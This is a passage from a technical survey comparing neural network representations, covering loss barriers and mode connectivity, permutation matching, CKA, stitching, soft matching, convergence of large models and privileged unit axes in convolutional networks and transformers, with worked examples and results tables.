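If a barrier goes with a change of mechanism, creating a barrier might force a network to give up an unwanted shortcut. Lubana and colleagues tried this with *connectivity-based fine-tuning*. It starts from a network that relies on the cue and uses 2,500 images without the cue. The method minimizes a sum of three terms:

- the ordinary loss on the images without the cue;
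- a barrier term, which pushes the loss on images *with* the cue toward 1 along the line between the original and the new network;
- an invariance term, which brings each class's average activations in the last hidden layer closer together for images with and without the cue.

The next table gives accuracy for networks with the cue on 70% of their original training images. On random images, a high score means that the network relies on the box instead of the picture.

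| Dataset and fine-tuning | No cue | With cue | Random cue | Random image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 75.8% | 98.6% | 27.7% | 78.6% |
| CIFAR-10, all three terms | 73.2% | 69.2% | 72.3% | 8.6% |
| CIFAR-10, no barrier term | 75.9% | 90.0% | 72.1% | 18.6% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 40.3% | 99.6% | 12.3% | 89.8% |
| CIFAR-100, all three terms | 38.5% | 66.7% | 34.7% | 21.2% |
| CIFAR-100, no barrier term | 40.2% | 99.9% | 13.7% | 88.9% |

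After ordinary fine-tuning with a medium learning rate, the networks still relied on the box. The full method almost eliminated this reliance on CIFAR-10 and greatly reduced it on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, the invariance term produced much of the reduction without any barrier. On CIFAR-100, it had almost no effect alone, which is the best evidence in the paper that moving a network across a loss barrier can change what it relies on.

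The barrier did not determine what the network would rely on instead. After fine-tuning on Dominoes without the invariance term, accuracy was 74.6% with no cue but only 28.2% with the correct cue. The network still depended on the cue, but had learned to use it as evidence against the right class.

### When the permutation search may be at fault

*Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) names two settings in which researchers commonly find linear mode connectivity: between networks that share an early part of their training, and between networks that are aligned after training. A loss barrier means something different in each setting.

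Fine-tuned copies of one pretrained network inherit its unit order. Juneja and colleagues checked this by running Ainsworth and colleagues' matching methods on their BERT models, and the best match found left every unit in place. Unit order is therefore an unlikely cause of the loss barriers between clusters of these models, though they note that a better permutation may exist. Independently trained networks don't share a unit order, so if a barrier remains between them after matching, they may work differently, or the search may have missed a good permutation.

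*Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) shows how much starting weights can matter. A projector is a small network that converts an image model's output into input for a language model. Two projectors with the same starting weights but different training data stayed connected. For two with the same data but different starting weights, an image-captioning score fell from about 80 for each projector to 0.7 at the midpoint between their weights. The interpolation did not reorder any units, so this drop does not show that the pair with the same training data had the more different mechanisms.

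In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made two copies of one untrained ResNet-20, changed as little as a single weight in one copy, and trained both on exactly the same sequence of data. By the end of training, there was a large loss barrier between the two networks. The same change had much less effect when they made it after 0.5% of the training.

Weight matching did not lower these barriers. Kwok and colleagues acknowledge that this could mean either that the networks compute different functions or that the search failed to find a good permutation. They favour the first explanation because weight matching usually lowers the barrier at least somewhat, even between networks with different starting weights. The networks' activations also became less alike as the barrier grew, which supports their view. But Ainsworth and colleagues' matching also left a barrier between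 ResNet-20 networks of the usual width, and less similar activations don't show that the networks rely on different properties of the images.

For transformers, the search may also be too narrow. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) describes symmetries beyond reordering units, and using them can reduce or even eliminate barriers. But *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) proves that in small networks, different training algorithms can reach zero-loss solutions separated by a genuine barrier. The proof concerns which solution the algorithm selects, and doesn't establish that the solutions depend on different properties of the input.

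### Newer evidence from fine-tuned models

Kwok and colleagues found barriers in other fine-tuned language models. They fine-tuned versions of BERT from three stages of pretraining, and on two of the five tasks the version with the most pretraining had the largest barriers. Longer pretraining could also make barriers larger in OLMo, a more recent language model fine-tuned on mathematics problems. So RoBERTa's longer pretraining can't by itself explain why it lacks clear clusters. Unlike in Juneja and colleagues' results, the distance between weights had little or no relation to the barrier in these models. These results confirm that fine-tuning one language model can produce barriers, but Kwok and colleagues did not test which shortcuts the models used.

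In other cases, fine-tuned models have no loss barrier between them. *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (2026) fine-tuned CLIP, a model that links images to text, on different sets with one example per class. On three datasets, all the barriers between the resulting models were zero, and points between two models had a lower loss than the models themselves.

*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) trained each of 18 models to follow certain rules, twice per rule with different seeds. The worst point on the line between the two trained models typically kept 98% of the gain from training. The paper also taught each of 11 models to answer in French, German or Spanish by two methods, either training on translated answers or training the model to behave as it did under a written instruction. The two results stayed connected in all 33 combinations of model and language. This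 supports the idea that networks with the same mechanism connect, at least when they start from the same pretrained model. However, the test measured only whether the models followed the rule or used the language, which two models could do in different ways.

A low-loss path between two networks is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism when the networks are large. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, found that larger language models can withstand larger random changes to their weights without losing performance. Two fine-tuned copies of a large model may therefore be connected by a low-loss path simply because fine-tuning changed their weights too little to harm performance.

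Connected networks can also make different mistakes. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) includes a 2022 study by Yunis and colleagues, who found whole regions of low loss between the end points of several runs. Few correct predictions were common to all the end points of a region, even though each end point was accurate. That number necessarily falls with more runs, so it exaggerates the difference between any two of them. But connected networks with identical mechanisms should make nearly the same mistakes.

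Similar outputs don't establish a shared mechanism either. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small transformers on facts about the relative positions of cities, varying only the seed. They then fine-tuned each one to compute angles between cities, using examples from within the Americas or within the rest of the world, and tested it on combinations of the two. The final pretraining losses were within 5% of each other, but test accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%.

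The fine-tuning seed mattered much less, except in models on the borderline between success and failure. BERT may be such a borderline case for MNLI, which would explain why the seed made such a difference there.

Yang and Park also tried to transfer the ability from a good model to two poor ones. Training the poor models to imitate the good model's outputs raised their agreement on the most likely next token from 81% to about 84%, but their accuracy on the test stayed at 7%. Training them to imitate the good model's internal activations raised their accuracy to 27% and 28%.

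## What do CKA and stitching measure that unit matching does not?

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) and stitching compare whole layers instead of pairs of units, so they can detect information that two networks share even when each network spreads it across its units differently. The meaning of a good score depends on which differences between the layers the measure ignores.

### What each measure ignores

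Suppose layer A has two uncorrelated units, x1 and x2, each with variance 1. The table compares layer A with four versions of a layer B. The last column uses canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which compares weighted sums of units.

| Units of B | Relation to A | Permutation correlation | CKA | CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x2 and x1 | Reordered | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x1 and 3·x2 | One unit rescaled | 1 | 0.78 | 1 |
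| (x1 + x2)/√2 and (x2 − x1)/√2 | Rotated by 45 degrees | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| x1 and x1 + x2/2 | Mixed and stretched | 0.72 | 0.74 | 1 |

When B is a rotated copy of A, x1 correlates at 0.71 with B's first unit and −0.71 with its second, while x2 correlates at 0.71 with both. The best one-to-one pairing therefore has an average correlation of 0.71. But B contains the same information as A, and any two inputs are the same distance apart in both.

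Permutation correlation stays the same when units are reordered or individually rescaled. CKA stays the same when units are reordered or when the whole layer is rotated, reflected or rescaled, but it changes if one unit grows relative to another. CCA stays the same under any invertible linear map, which includes all of these changes. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* points out that a measure unaffected by both rotations and the scale of each unit must also be unaffected by every invertible linear map, as CCA is. This is because any such map is a rotation followed by a rescaling of each axis and another rotation (counting reflections as rotations).

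The same paper gives two reasons not to use a measure that ignores all invertible linear maps. If a layer has at least as many units as there are test inputs, such a measure usually gives the same score whatever the networks have learned. With three inputs and three units, for example, some linear map will almost always turn one layer's activations into the other's exactly. The measure also ignores how strongly a layer responds along each direction. Two networks that share only their strongest directions get the same score as two that share only their weakest, although the strongest directions tend to recur between runs.

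### How linear CKA works

Let X and Y hold the activations of two layers, with one row per input and one column per unit, after subtracting each unit's average. Linear CKA is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, write this as a ratio of covariances, which makes small cases easy to check. In the example with the 45-degree rotation, the four covariances between a unit of A and a unit of B are all 0.71 or −0.71, so their squares add up to 2. Each layer's own covariances contribute √2 to the denominator, and CKA is 2/(√2 · √2) = 1.

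The formula also compares how the two networks relate inputs to each other. The entries of XXᵀ measure how similarly the first network represents each pair of inputs, and the entries of YYᵀ do the same for the second. Multiplying the matching entries and adding up the products gives ‖YᵀX‖². CKA is therefore high if inputs that one network represents similarly are also similar in the other. It doesn't require pairing units, so the layers can have different widths.

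By 2019, studies using CCA and groups of matching units had found little similarity between the middle layers of separate runs. That year, *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* brought CKA into the debate and proposed a test of the measures. The researchers trained ten networks with ten layers each on CIFAR-10, from different seeds. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another, which should be the layer at the same depth. CKA identified the correct layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and between 1.4% and 15.1% for the methods based on CCA. Guessing would be right roughly 10% of the time. In transformers, all the measures passed the test, including those based on CCA.

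The result shows that a layer usually resembles its counterpart in another run more than it resembles other layers, but the resemblance could still be weak. The test also assumes that layers at the same depth should be similar, so it is better evidence about the measures than about the networks.

### A few directions or inputs can dominate CKA

CKA can be written as a sum over pairs of directions, one from each layer. Each pair contributes the squared overlap of its two directions multiplied by the variance along each, so high-variance directions contribute more. Weight matching favours these directions for much the same reason.

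Suppose two layers each have one direction with variance 10 and ten directions with variance 1. They share the first direction, but the other ten are unrelated. CKA is then 10²/(10² + 10 · 1²) = 100/110, or about 0.91, although half the variance and ten of the eleven directions have no counterpart. CCA, which ignores variance, gives 1/11, or about 0.09. CKA, like the loss barrier, would barely change if the unrelated directions contained dozens of detectors for rare features.

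CKA can also be low when one layer contains all the information in the other. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, imagine adding 1,000 units of random noise to a layer, which removes none of the original information. If the original layer has 50 uncorrelated units and all 1,050 units have equal variance, CKA between the old and new layers is 50/√(50 · 1,050), or about 0.22. Superposition can lower CKA too, if two networks represent the same features with different overlaps.

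A few inputs can influence CKA as much as a few directions can. Suppose one photograph in a thousand produces activations 100 times as large as the others in both networks. That photograph's similarity to itself then dominates XXᵀ and YYᵀ, and CKA will be close to 1 even if the networks arrange the other 999 photographs in unrelated ways. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) lists this among CKA's known faults, along with sensitivity to the choice of inputs and general brittleness.

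### Stitching tests whether one network can use another's activations

Stitching tests whether a network still works when another network supplies its early layers. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the method in 2015 and found that some early layers of a network trained on photographs of places were compatible with AlexNet. Bansal and colleagues developed it into a general way to compare networks.

They take two trained networks, A and B, and freeze their weights. An input passes through the first ℓ layers of B, then through a simple map s, and then through the layers of A that come after layer ℓ:

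stitched output = A_after ℓ(s(B_up to ℓ(x))).

Training adjusts only s. The *stitching penalty* is the error of the stitched network minus the error of A. In convolutional networks, s is a 1 × 1 convolution, which replaces the units at each position in the image with weighted sums of the units at that position. It can reorder, rotate, stretch or discard units, but it can't combine information from different positions.

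Bansal and colleagues trained two networks of each of six designs on CIFAR-10, including ResNets of several widths and depths and a vision transformer. The stitching penalty was at most about 3 percentage points at any layer, while CKA between the two networks varied widely and could be as low as 0. Stitching also worked when the two networks were trained on entirely different sets of images. When B was untrained, the penalty was high, especially at later layers, so the map s was not simply learning the task.

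They call this property *stitching connectivity* and conjecture that nearly all separately trained networks of the same design have it. It holds at ordinary widths, where averaging the weights often fails even after permutation. One reason is that stitching runs one network's layers after the other's instead of averaging their weights, so it avoids both the loss of variance and the interference between the two sets of weights.

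Networks trained in very different ways could be stitched too. For a ResNet-18 trained with labels and another trained by SimCLR, a method that learns from unlabelled images, the penalty was at most 3 points, while CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, a survey by Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), describes a 2021 comparison which suggests that such networks have very similar middle layers but different last layers. The last layers of the network trained with labels emphasized the classes, while those of the other emphasized whatever stays constant when an image is cropped or recoloured.

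Unlike CKA, stitching can show that one network's layers are better than another's. When Bansal and colleagues gave a network trained on 10,000 images the early layers of one trained on 25,000, its accuracy improved. Layers from a wide network improved a narrow one, but not the other way round. They also trained a network only to distinguish animals from objects. The first half of its layers worked as well as the first half from a network trained on all ten classes, so early layers evidently represent much that their own task doesn't require.

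### Good stitching does not require the same information

A low stitching penalty shows that a linear map can turn B's activations into inputs that A's later layers can use. Those inputs don't have to resemble the activations that A's own early layers produce.

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that they could connect a late layer of the sending network to a much earlier layer of the receiving network and still get high accuracy in small ResNets. They suspect that the stitching map produces activations that differ from those the receiving layers normally receive but happen to give similar results.

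For example, if the sending layer already encodes which of ten classes an image belongs to, the map can store one pattern of activations per class and pass on the same "typical cat" pattern for every cat. The receiving network then classifies the image correctly, but it gets no information about the cat's colour, pose or background, which its own early layers would have represented.

One safeguard is to fit the map by least squares, so that it reproduces the receiving network's own activations as closely as possible. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) uses the quality of this fit as a similarity score. A map that stored only one pattern per class would score badly because it would miss all the variation within each class. However, the score also counts variation that neither network uses.

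Insulla and colleagues derive an upper bound on the extra error from stitching. The bound depends on a form of CKA and holds if the later layers don't amplify small differences without limit. High alignment should therefore make stitching work. But stitching can also work when alignment is low, as Bansal and colleagues found with layers that had a CKA of 0.35.

### Why ReLU allows only reordering and positive rescaling

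In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) tested whether a permutation alone can join two networks that a general linear map can join. They first worked out which changes to a layer leave the network's function intact, given its nonlinearity.

Let σ be the nonlinearity. They look for invertible matrices M for which there is another invertible matrix N with

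σ(M·x) = N·σ(x) for every x.

If such an N exists, a network can apply M before the nonlinearity and the next layer can undo the effect. For ReLU, M can swap two units and double one of them, because ReLU(2·x1) = 2·ReLU(x1). A negative factor doesn't work, because it would turn the unit on for exactly the inputs that used to turn it off.

Mixing units doesn't work either. Suppose a new unit computes a·x1 + b·x2 before the ReLU, with a and b positive. It gives a for the input (1, 0) and b for (0, 1), so the right-hand side must be a·ReLU(x1) + b·ReLU(x2). But for the input (1, −1), the left-hand side is ReLU(a − b) and the right-hand side is a, which are equal only if b is 0. If a or b is negative, the equation fails for an input with a single nonzero entry. Each new unit can therefore depend on only one old unit, scaled by a positive factor, which leaves permutations combined with positive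 rescaling.

The sigmoid, an S-shaped function, allows only permutations, while a layer with no nonlinearity allows any invertible map. These symmetries come from the architecture, so training could still produce two ReLU layers that happen to be close to a rotation of each other.

Godfrey and colleagues then stitched pairs of five-layer convolutional networks, each with about 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Stitching with an unrestricted linear map lost almost no accuracy. When they restricted the map to a permutation with positive rescaling, the loss was below 10 percentage points at all but one of the layers they tested. The loss grew with depth at first, then fell at the last layer tested. In ResNet20, the restricted map did considerably worse, especially in later layers and inside the blocks that shortcuts skip.

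A loss below 10 points doesn't by itself show that units match. The researchers chose each permutation by minimizing the stitched network's error, so, as with the straight-through estimator, it need not pair similar units. The restricted map did beat linear maps that passed only one or a few weighted sums to the next network, even though those maps had more parameters, so flexibility alone doesn't explain the result.

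They also compared the activations directly, using a score that equals 1 if an allowed map turns one layer exactly into the other. When the map could only permute and rescale units, the score was 0.62 in an early layer and 0.44 in a later one. By their formula, these scores correspond to average cosine similarities between paired units of about 0.71 and 0.38. Allowing any rotation raised the scores to only 0.77 and 0.51. The layers of these networks are therefore not just rotated copies of each other, although a general linear map can translate between them well enough to preserve accuracy.

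### Matching units in layers of unequal size

A permutation needs equal numbers of units in both layers. Semi-matching, which lets several units share a partner, works for unequal layers but tends to give wide layers higher scores. In an example from *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023), layers X and Y have three units each and nothing in common, while layer Z has six units, one copy of each unit in X and Y. Semi-matching gives a perfect score both for X with Z and for Y with Z, which might suggest that X and Y are alike.

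Their alternative treats matching as a delivery problem. Each of the m units in the first layer has 1/m of a load to deliver, and each of the n units in the second must receive 1/n. Units may split their loads. The soft matching score is

max over P of: Σ P_ij · corr(i, j),

where P_ij is the amount that unit i sends to unit j. The soft matching distance uses the same plan, but adds up squared differences between units instead of correlations. If the layers have the same size, the best plan is an ordinary permutation and the score equals the permutation correlation. In the example, each unit in X has 1/3 to deliver but its copy in Z accepts only 1/6. The other half has to go to unrelated units, so the score is 0.5.

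Soft matching also handles the earlier case of six face units against five, in which the sixth is the sum of the other network's five. Each of the five identical pairs gets a weight of 1/6, and the sixth unit's 1/6 is split evenly among the other network's five units, with a correlation of 0.45 to each. The score is 5/6 + 0.45/6, or about 0.91, compared with 0.83 if the sixth unit has to be paired with an unrelated unit. The score stays below 1 because soft matching can split a unit's weight among several partners but can't add the partners' responses together.

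The unit-matching score falls when one of the layers is rotated, but CKA does not change. Khosla and Williams randomly rotated the first-layer filters of AlexNet, and hardly any recognizable edge detectors remained. The original and rotated versions would be identical under CKA and CCA.

Soft matching, the stricter measure, can also change a study's conclusions. Khosla and Williams compared four image classifiers with brain scans of four people who had looked at the same 1,000 photographs. When they used a linear map to predict the scans, all four classifiers did about equally well on three visual pathways. Under soft matching, convolutional networks matched the pathway associated with recognizing objects better than transformers did, and all four classifiers matched that pathway better than the other two pathways.

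### Are larger models converging on one representation?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that as networks become more capable, their representations grow more alike, even between image and text models, because they approach a shared statistical model of reality. The hypothesis is about whole representations and doesn't include a claim that the models have matching units.

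The evidence comes largely from *mutual nearest neighbours*. For each input, such as a photograph paired with its caption, researchers find the k closest other inputs in each model. The score is the average share of these neighbours that the two models have in common. If k is 10 and the two lists share three inputs, that input scores 0.3. The score does not depend on how far away the neighbours are.

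Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two reasons why larger models can look more alike than they are. First, CKA rises with width even for unrelated layers. If two layers have 1,000 independent units each and are compared on only 1,000 inputs, the expected CKA is about 0.5, while the expected overlap of ten nearest neighbours is 0.01. Second, deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, so a study that reports the best pair will find a higher score by chance.

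They corrected for both problems by shuffling the pairing of inputs between the two models and repeating the whole search for the best pair of layers. They then counted only the part of the score above what shuffled inputs typically produce. After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in CKA and similar measures disappeared, but larger models still matched more closely in which inputs were neighbours. The same bias may have exaggerated the rise of CKA with width in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*.

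Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on local neighbourhoods. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) objected that the comparison with CKA changed two things at once, since CKA covers the whole space and also depends on distances. They added a measure that covers the whole space without depending on distances directly. It links all the inputs into a single network with the shortest possible total length, then counts how many links two models share. This measure also rose with model size after the correction, but the trend weakened when they required the lengths of the shared links to agree as well.

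How strictly the lengths had to agree matters here. Each shared link counts for

exp(−|log(distance in one model / distance in the other)| / τ),

after scaling each model's distances to a common range. With a τ of 1, a link that is 10% longer in one model counts for 0.91. With a τ of 0.01, which You and colleagues call moderate, it counts for less than 0.0001. The failure of the stricter tests therefore doesn't show that distances differ much. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) takes up this issue by ordering the criteria, including how much mismatch they tolerate, and asking which training conditions make agreement reliable across separate runs.

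Similar representations don't guarantee similar behaviour either. In 2022, Jones and colleagues proposed that image classifiers become nearly universal when trained to be robust to small, deliberately misleading changes in the images. Klabunde and colleagues tested this with four similarity measures. On ImageNet, more robust models had more similar representations, but on CIFAR-10 and a 100-class version of ImageNet, only the nearest-neighbour measure showed that trend.

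The models' predictions for ordinary images agreed less as robustness increased. On ImageNet, three of the four measures gave the representations higher similarity scores for images on which two models disagreed than for images on which they agreed. Klabunde and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to the final classification layer. When they replaced it with a newly trained one, the models agreed more often, although they were slightly less accurate.

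They also used images altered to contain mainly the properties that one model relies on. On these images, more robust models had more similar predictions and representations in every dataset they tested. This is better evidence of a shared mechanism than CKA on ordinary photographs, where different properties often occur together.

### What if CKA is high but permutation correlation is low?

This combination shows that two networks arrange the test inputs similarly along their strongest directions, but use different units to do so. It rules out a close match between units, but does not show how much else the networks share.

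Two networks can have high CKA and a permutation correlation of about 0.5 whether they share all their directions or only one. Suppose each network has four uncorrelated units of equal variance, and the second network's units are a rotation of the first's that spreads each unit evenly across all four. CKA is 1 and permutation correlation is 0.5. Now suppose each network has eleven units, and the two networks share one direction with a variance of 10, while their other ten directions each have a variance of 1 and are unrelated. If all the units contribute equally to the shared direction, it accounts for half of each unit's variance. CKA is then 0.91 and permutation correlation is about 0.5.

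The first pair of networks represents exactly the same information along different axes. The second pair shares only one direction, perhaps one as simple as overall brightness. A linear map fitted on some inputs and tested on others would separate the two cases, because it would predict all of the other network's activity in the first case but only half in the second. Recomputing CKA without the strongest directions would also help, because it would stay at 1 for the first pair but fall to about chance for the second.

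## Could networks hold the same features along rotated axes?

Two networks with a high CKA but a low permutation correlation might hold the same information along rotated axes. Training could easily produce such pairs if a network worked equally well with its features along any axes, because each seed could then lead to different axes. Training would rarely produce them if the unit axes are *privileged*, meaning that features tend to lie along single units and that rotating the representation loses something.

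### Why the nonlinearity favours unit axes

Without a nonlinearity, the next layer could undo any rotation, so no axes would be privileged. A ReLU prevents this and can lose information when features don't lie along single units. Suppose x1 and x2 are the amounts of two features in an image, so neither is negative. If each feature has its own unit, both pass through the ReLU unchanged. If we first rotate the layer by 45 degrees, the units hold (x1 + x2)/√2 and (x2 − x1)/√2. For the input (2, 0) these are 1.41 and −1.41, and for (1, 1) they are 1.41 and 0. After the ReLU, both inputs give (1.41, 0), so no later layer can distinguish them. A large bias could preserve the difference by keeping both units above zero, but then the ReLU would have no effect and the layer would be linear.

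In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) tested whether the nonlinearity causes features to line up with units by applying it along other axes. The networks were small autoencoders, which compress images and then reconstruct them. In one of them, a layer of 24 units applied tanh, an S-shaped function, along 48 directions that mostly did not coincide with the units. After training, the activations clustered around some of those directions and not around the unit axes. There was no such clustering before training. No nonlinearity came before the measured layer, so the learned weights must have produced the pattern. In these networks, activations cluster around the unit axes only if the nonlinearity acts along them.

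Transformers also have a component with no such nonlinearity, the *residual stream*, which is a running sum that the layers read and write. Each attention layer, which moves information between tokens, reads from the stream through weight matrices and adds its result back through another. The feed-forward layers do the same, with a hidden layer of ordinary units in between. If we rotate everything the layers write and reverse the rotation in everything they read, the network's output stays the same.

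Normalization is the only nonlinear step on this path. A common version, RMSNorm, divides the activations by a multiple of their length, which a rotation doesn't change. An older version, LayerNorm, depends on the axes, but *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* shows how to rewrite it as RMSNorm by moving the axis-dependent parts into neighbouring weight matrices. The architecture therefore gives the residual stream no privileged axes. Training might still create them, because the optimizer Adam scales each weight's update separately, so its steps depend on the axes.

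### Rotating a trained network

Brown and colleagues tested whether a network can adapt to new axes. They took a small convolutional network with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and applied a random rotation to the first layer's values just before the ReLU. They froze that layer and retrained all the later ones on the same data. Then they rotated the second layer, froze the first two and retrained the rest, and so on through the network.

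The later layers could not make up for the rotations. The error increased substantially, and it increased more when the rotations reached deeper layers. The increase was similar to that in a network whose early layers stayed frozen at random weights. Rotating and freezing a single layer also raised the error, again more in deeper layers.

A rotation is reversible, so it destroys no information before the ReLU. The damage must come from applying the ReLU along the wrong axes, as in the example with two features. The rotated layers kept the subspace that training had found but were hardly more useful than layers with random weights, which suggests that much of a trained layer's usefulness depends on its axes.

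Separate runs reach similar accuracy even though their units match poorly. Brown and colleagues conclude that the axes matter but that no single set of axes is necessary.

The early layers may influence which set a run ends up with. In another experiment, Brown and colleagues copied the first few blocks of layers from a trained network into a second network, froze them, and trained the rest of the second network from new random weights. With just two blocks frozen, the permutation correlation between the networks was significantly higher. This held for ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional design, on CIFAR-10 and for a vision transformer on ImageNet. Both designs have a residual stream, which could carry the axes of the early blocks to later layers.

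If so, part of the usual mismatch between runs comes from an arbitrary choice of axes early in the network rather than from different features. But the experiment can't settle this, because networks that share their early blocks may also learn more similar features later.

### Do the same axes recur in different systems?

Another test for privileged axes is whether unrelated systems share them. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues tested this for vision networks, hearing networks and the sensory areas of the brain in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (2025, published in full in 2026). They matched each unit in one system with the most similar unit in another, then gradually rotated one of the systems. For brain scans, a unit is a voxel, a small block of tissue. As in Kapoor and colleagues' test on ResNet18, the original axes matched better than randomly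 rotated ones.

*Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* (2025) points out that artificial networks, like brains, develop units for particular classes of object, although none of these classes has any biological importance to the networks. This makes it harder to argue that brains have special axes for faces, places and food because these things matter to people.

De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test on the residual streams of 12 language models in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. The models come from six families, range from 124 million to 3 billion parameters, and include Mamba, which does not use attention. The researchers ran each model on 627 sentences and averaged each unit's activation over the tokens in a sentence. They left out the first token because its activations were often orders of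 magnitude larger than the others and had inflated the results.

They chose each unit's partner on 60% of the sentences and measured the correlation on another 20%. As in semi-matching, several units could share a partner. All comparisons between models used Pythia-160M as the reference. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. A Pythia-160M trained from another seed matched best, at 0.30, but rotation lowered its score by about the same amount.

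De Varda and colleagues also compared the models with brain scans of people reading the same sentences and with five sets of linguistic labels and ratings. The next table shows how much a random rotation reduced the correlation in each case.

| Compared with | Average reduction | Comparisons with a reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Other language models | 0.021 | 12 of 12 |
| Brain scans, 384 sentences | 0.011 | 12 of 12 |
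| Brain scans, 243 sentences | 0.019 | 12 of 12 |
| Correct endings on invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 |
| Grammatical sentences | 0.018 | 12 of 12 |
| Correct categories, such as caterpillars as insects | 0.046 | 10 of 12 |
| Ratings of words by sight, hearing and other senses | 0.054 | 11 of 12 |
| Ratings of words by emotional tone | 0.032 | 9 of 12 |

The comparisons with models and brains test whether axes recur, and those with labels and ratings test whether axes are interpretable. Either property could occur without the other, but here the original axes did better on both.

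### How small is the effect?

De Varda and colleagues call the axes *partially canonical*. A random rotation would make no difference if the axes were fully arbitrary, and no rotation would improve on them if they were fully canonical. To test the second possibility, the researchers searched for the rotation that gave the best unit matches, then scored it on sentences not used in the search. It beat the original axes for all 12 models on every comparison, by a small margin for the brain scans and a large one for the others. One rotation fitted to all the linguistic tests together did about as well as a separate one for each, so the improvement doesn't depend on tailoring the axes to a single test.

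The advantage of the original axes over random ones is small. Between language models, a random rotation lowers the correlation by only about 8%, from 0.27 to 0.25, which reduces the share of a unit's variance explained from about 7% to about 6%. The relative reductions are larger in the brain results, at 17% and 27%, but those correlations were only about 0.07 before rotation.

The effect is consistent, however. All 12 comparisons between models went the same way, which gives a p-value of 0.0005, the lowest the test can produce with 12 comparisons. But the comparisons all involve the same Pythia model, so they are not independent, and a peculiarity of that model could affect them all. The results for brains and linguistic features don't have this weakness. Together, the results make a good case that the effect is real, but the unit axes of the residual stream still seem much closer to arbitrary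 than to canonical.

Rotated units predict another model's units almost as well as the originals do, even though each one is a random blend of all the original units. Much of the measured similarity presumably comes from a few broad properties of the sentences, such as length or topic, that influence most units. Averaging over tokens could add to this effect by diluting the signal from any unit that responds to one particular word.

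The small preference for unit axes is mostly learned. De Varda and colleagues followed pairs of Pythia models of five sizes through training. At the start, the unit axes scored 0.003 higher than random ones, a difference not distinguishable from zero. By the end, the difference had grown to 0.014, with the largest increase after about 60 billion tokens. In the vision networks that Kapoor and colleagues studied, however, alignment appeared early in training.

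Besides Adam, the feed-forward layers may also explain this. Their units do have an elementwise nonlinearity, and they write into the residual stream. If a few of these units supply most of the input to one coordinate of the stream, that coordinate may respond to the same things they do. De Varda and colleagues leave testing this to future work.

The original axes come much closer to the best rotation in vision and hearing networks than in language networks. De Varda and colleagues suggest that language may require each unit to help represent more properties. Part of the difference may instead come from where they measured, because the residual stream lacks the nonlinearity that privileges the units of a convolutional layer.

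### Why transformers need more than reordering

If the axes of the residual stream are nearly arbitrary, reordering its coordinates should not be enough to align two transformers. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* tests this by giving each component the kind of alignment its architecture allows. The method reorders the feed-forward units and the attention heads, which are the parts of an attention layer that run in parallel. It applies a single rotation to the residual stream throughout the network, because all the layers share it.

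Weight matching finds this rotation by minimizing

‖R_A − R_B·O‖²,

where R_A and R_B contain the weights that read and write the stream in the two networks, and O is the rotation. This problem has an exact solution. *Learned matching* starts from the weight-matching result and adjusts the alignment to reduce the loss near the midpoint between the networks. The researchers tested both methods on small vision transformers and small models of the GPT-2 type, all with six layers. They also ran a version of learned matching that could only reorder the residual stream.

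| Alignment | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching with a rotation | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, reordering only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching with a rotation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Allowing a rotation removes the remaining loss barrier in the vision transformers and about three quarters of it in the language models. We would expect this if separate runs hold similar information in the residual stream along different axes.

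But a rotation of a stream with 256 coordinates has 256 · 255/2 = 32,640 adjustable parameters, and the method tunes them on the training data. Like the straight-through estimator, it could find a low-loss midpoint without matching similar features, which makes a low barrier less convincing. Rotations found by weight matching are better evidence of similarity because weight matching uses no data, but they did not clearly outperform learned reordering. Their barrier was lower on CIFAR-10, higher on CIFAR-100 and almost the same for language.

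The paper shows that learned matching hardly changes the weight-matching solution. The order of the units and heads stays essentially the same, and the rotation changes only by fairly small angles, so the final alignment still comes mostly from similarity between the weights. As further evidence that the rotations are largely arbitrary, the paper notes that their angles are spread evenly around the circle. This is weak evidence against reordering, because the angles of a large random permutation are spread in much the same way.

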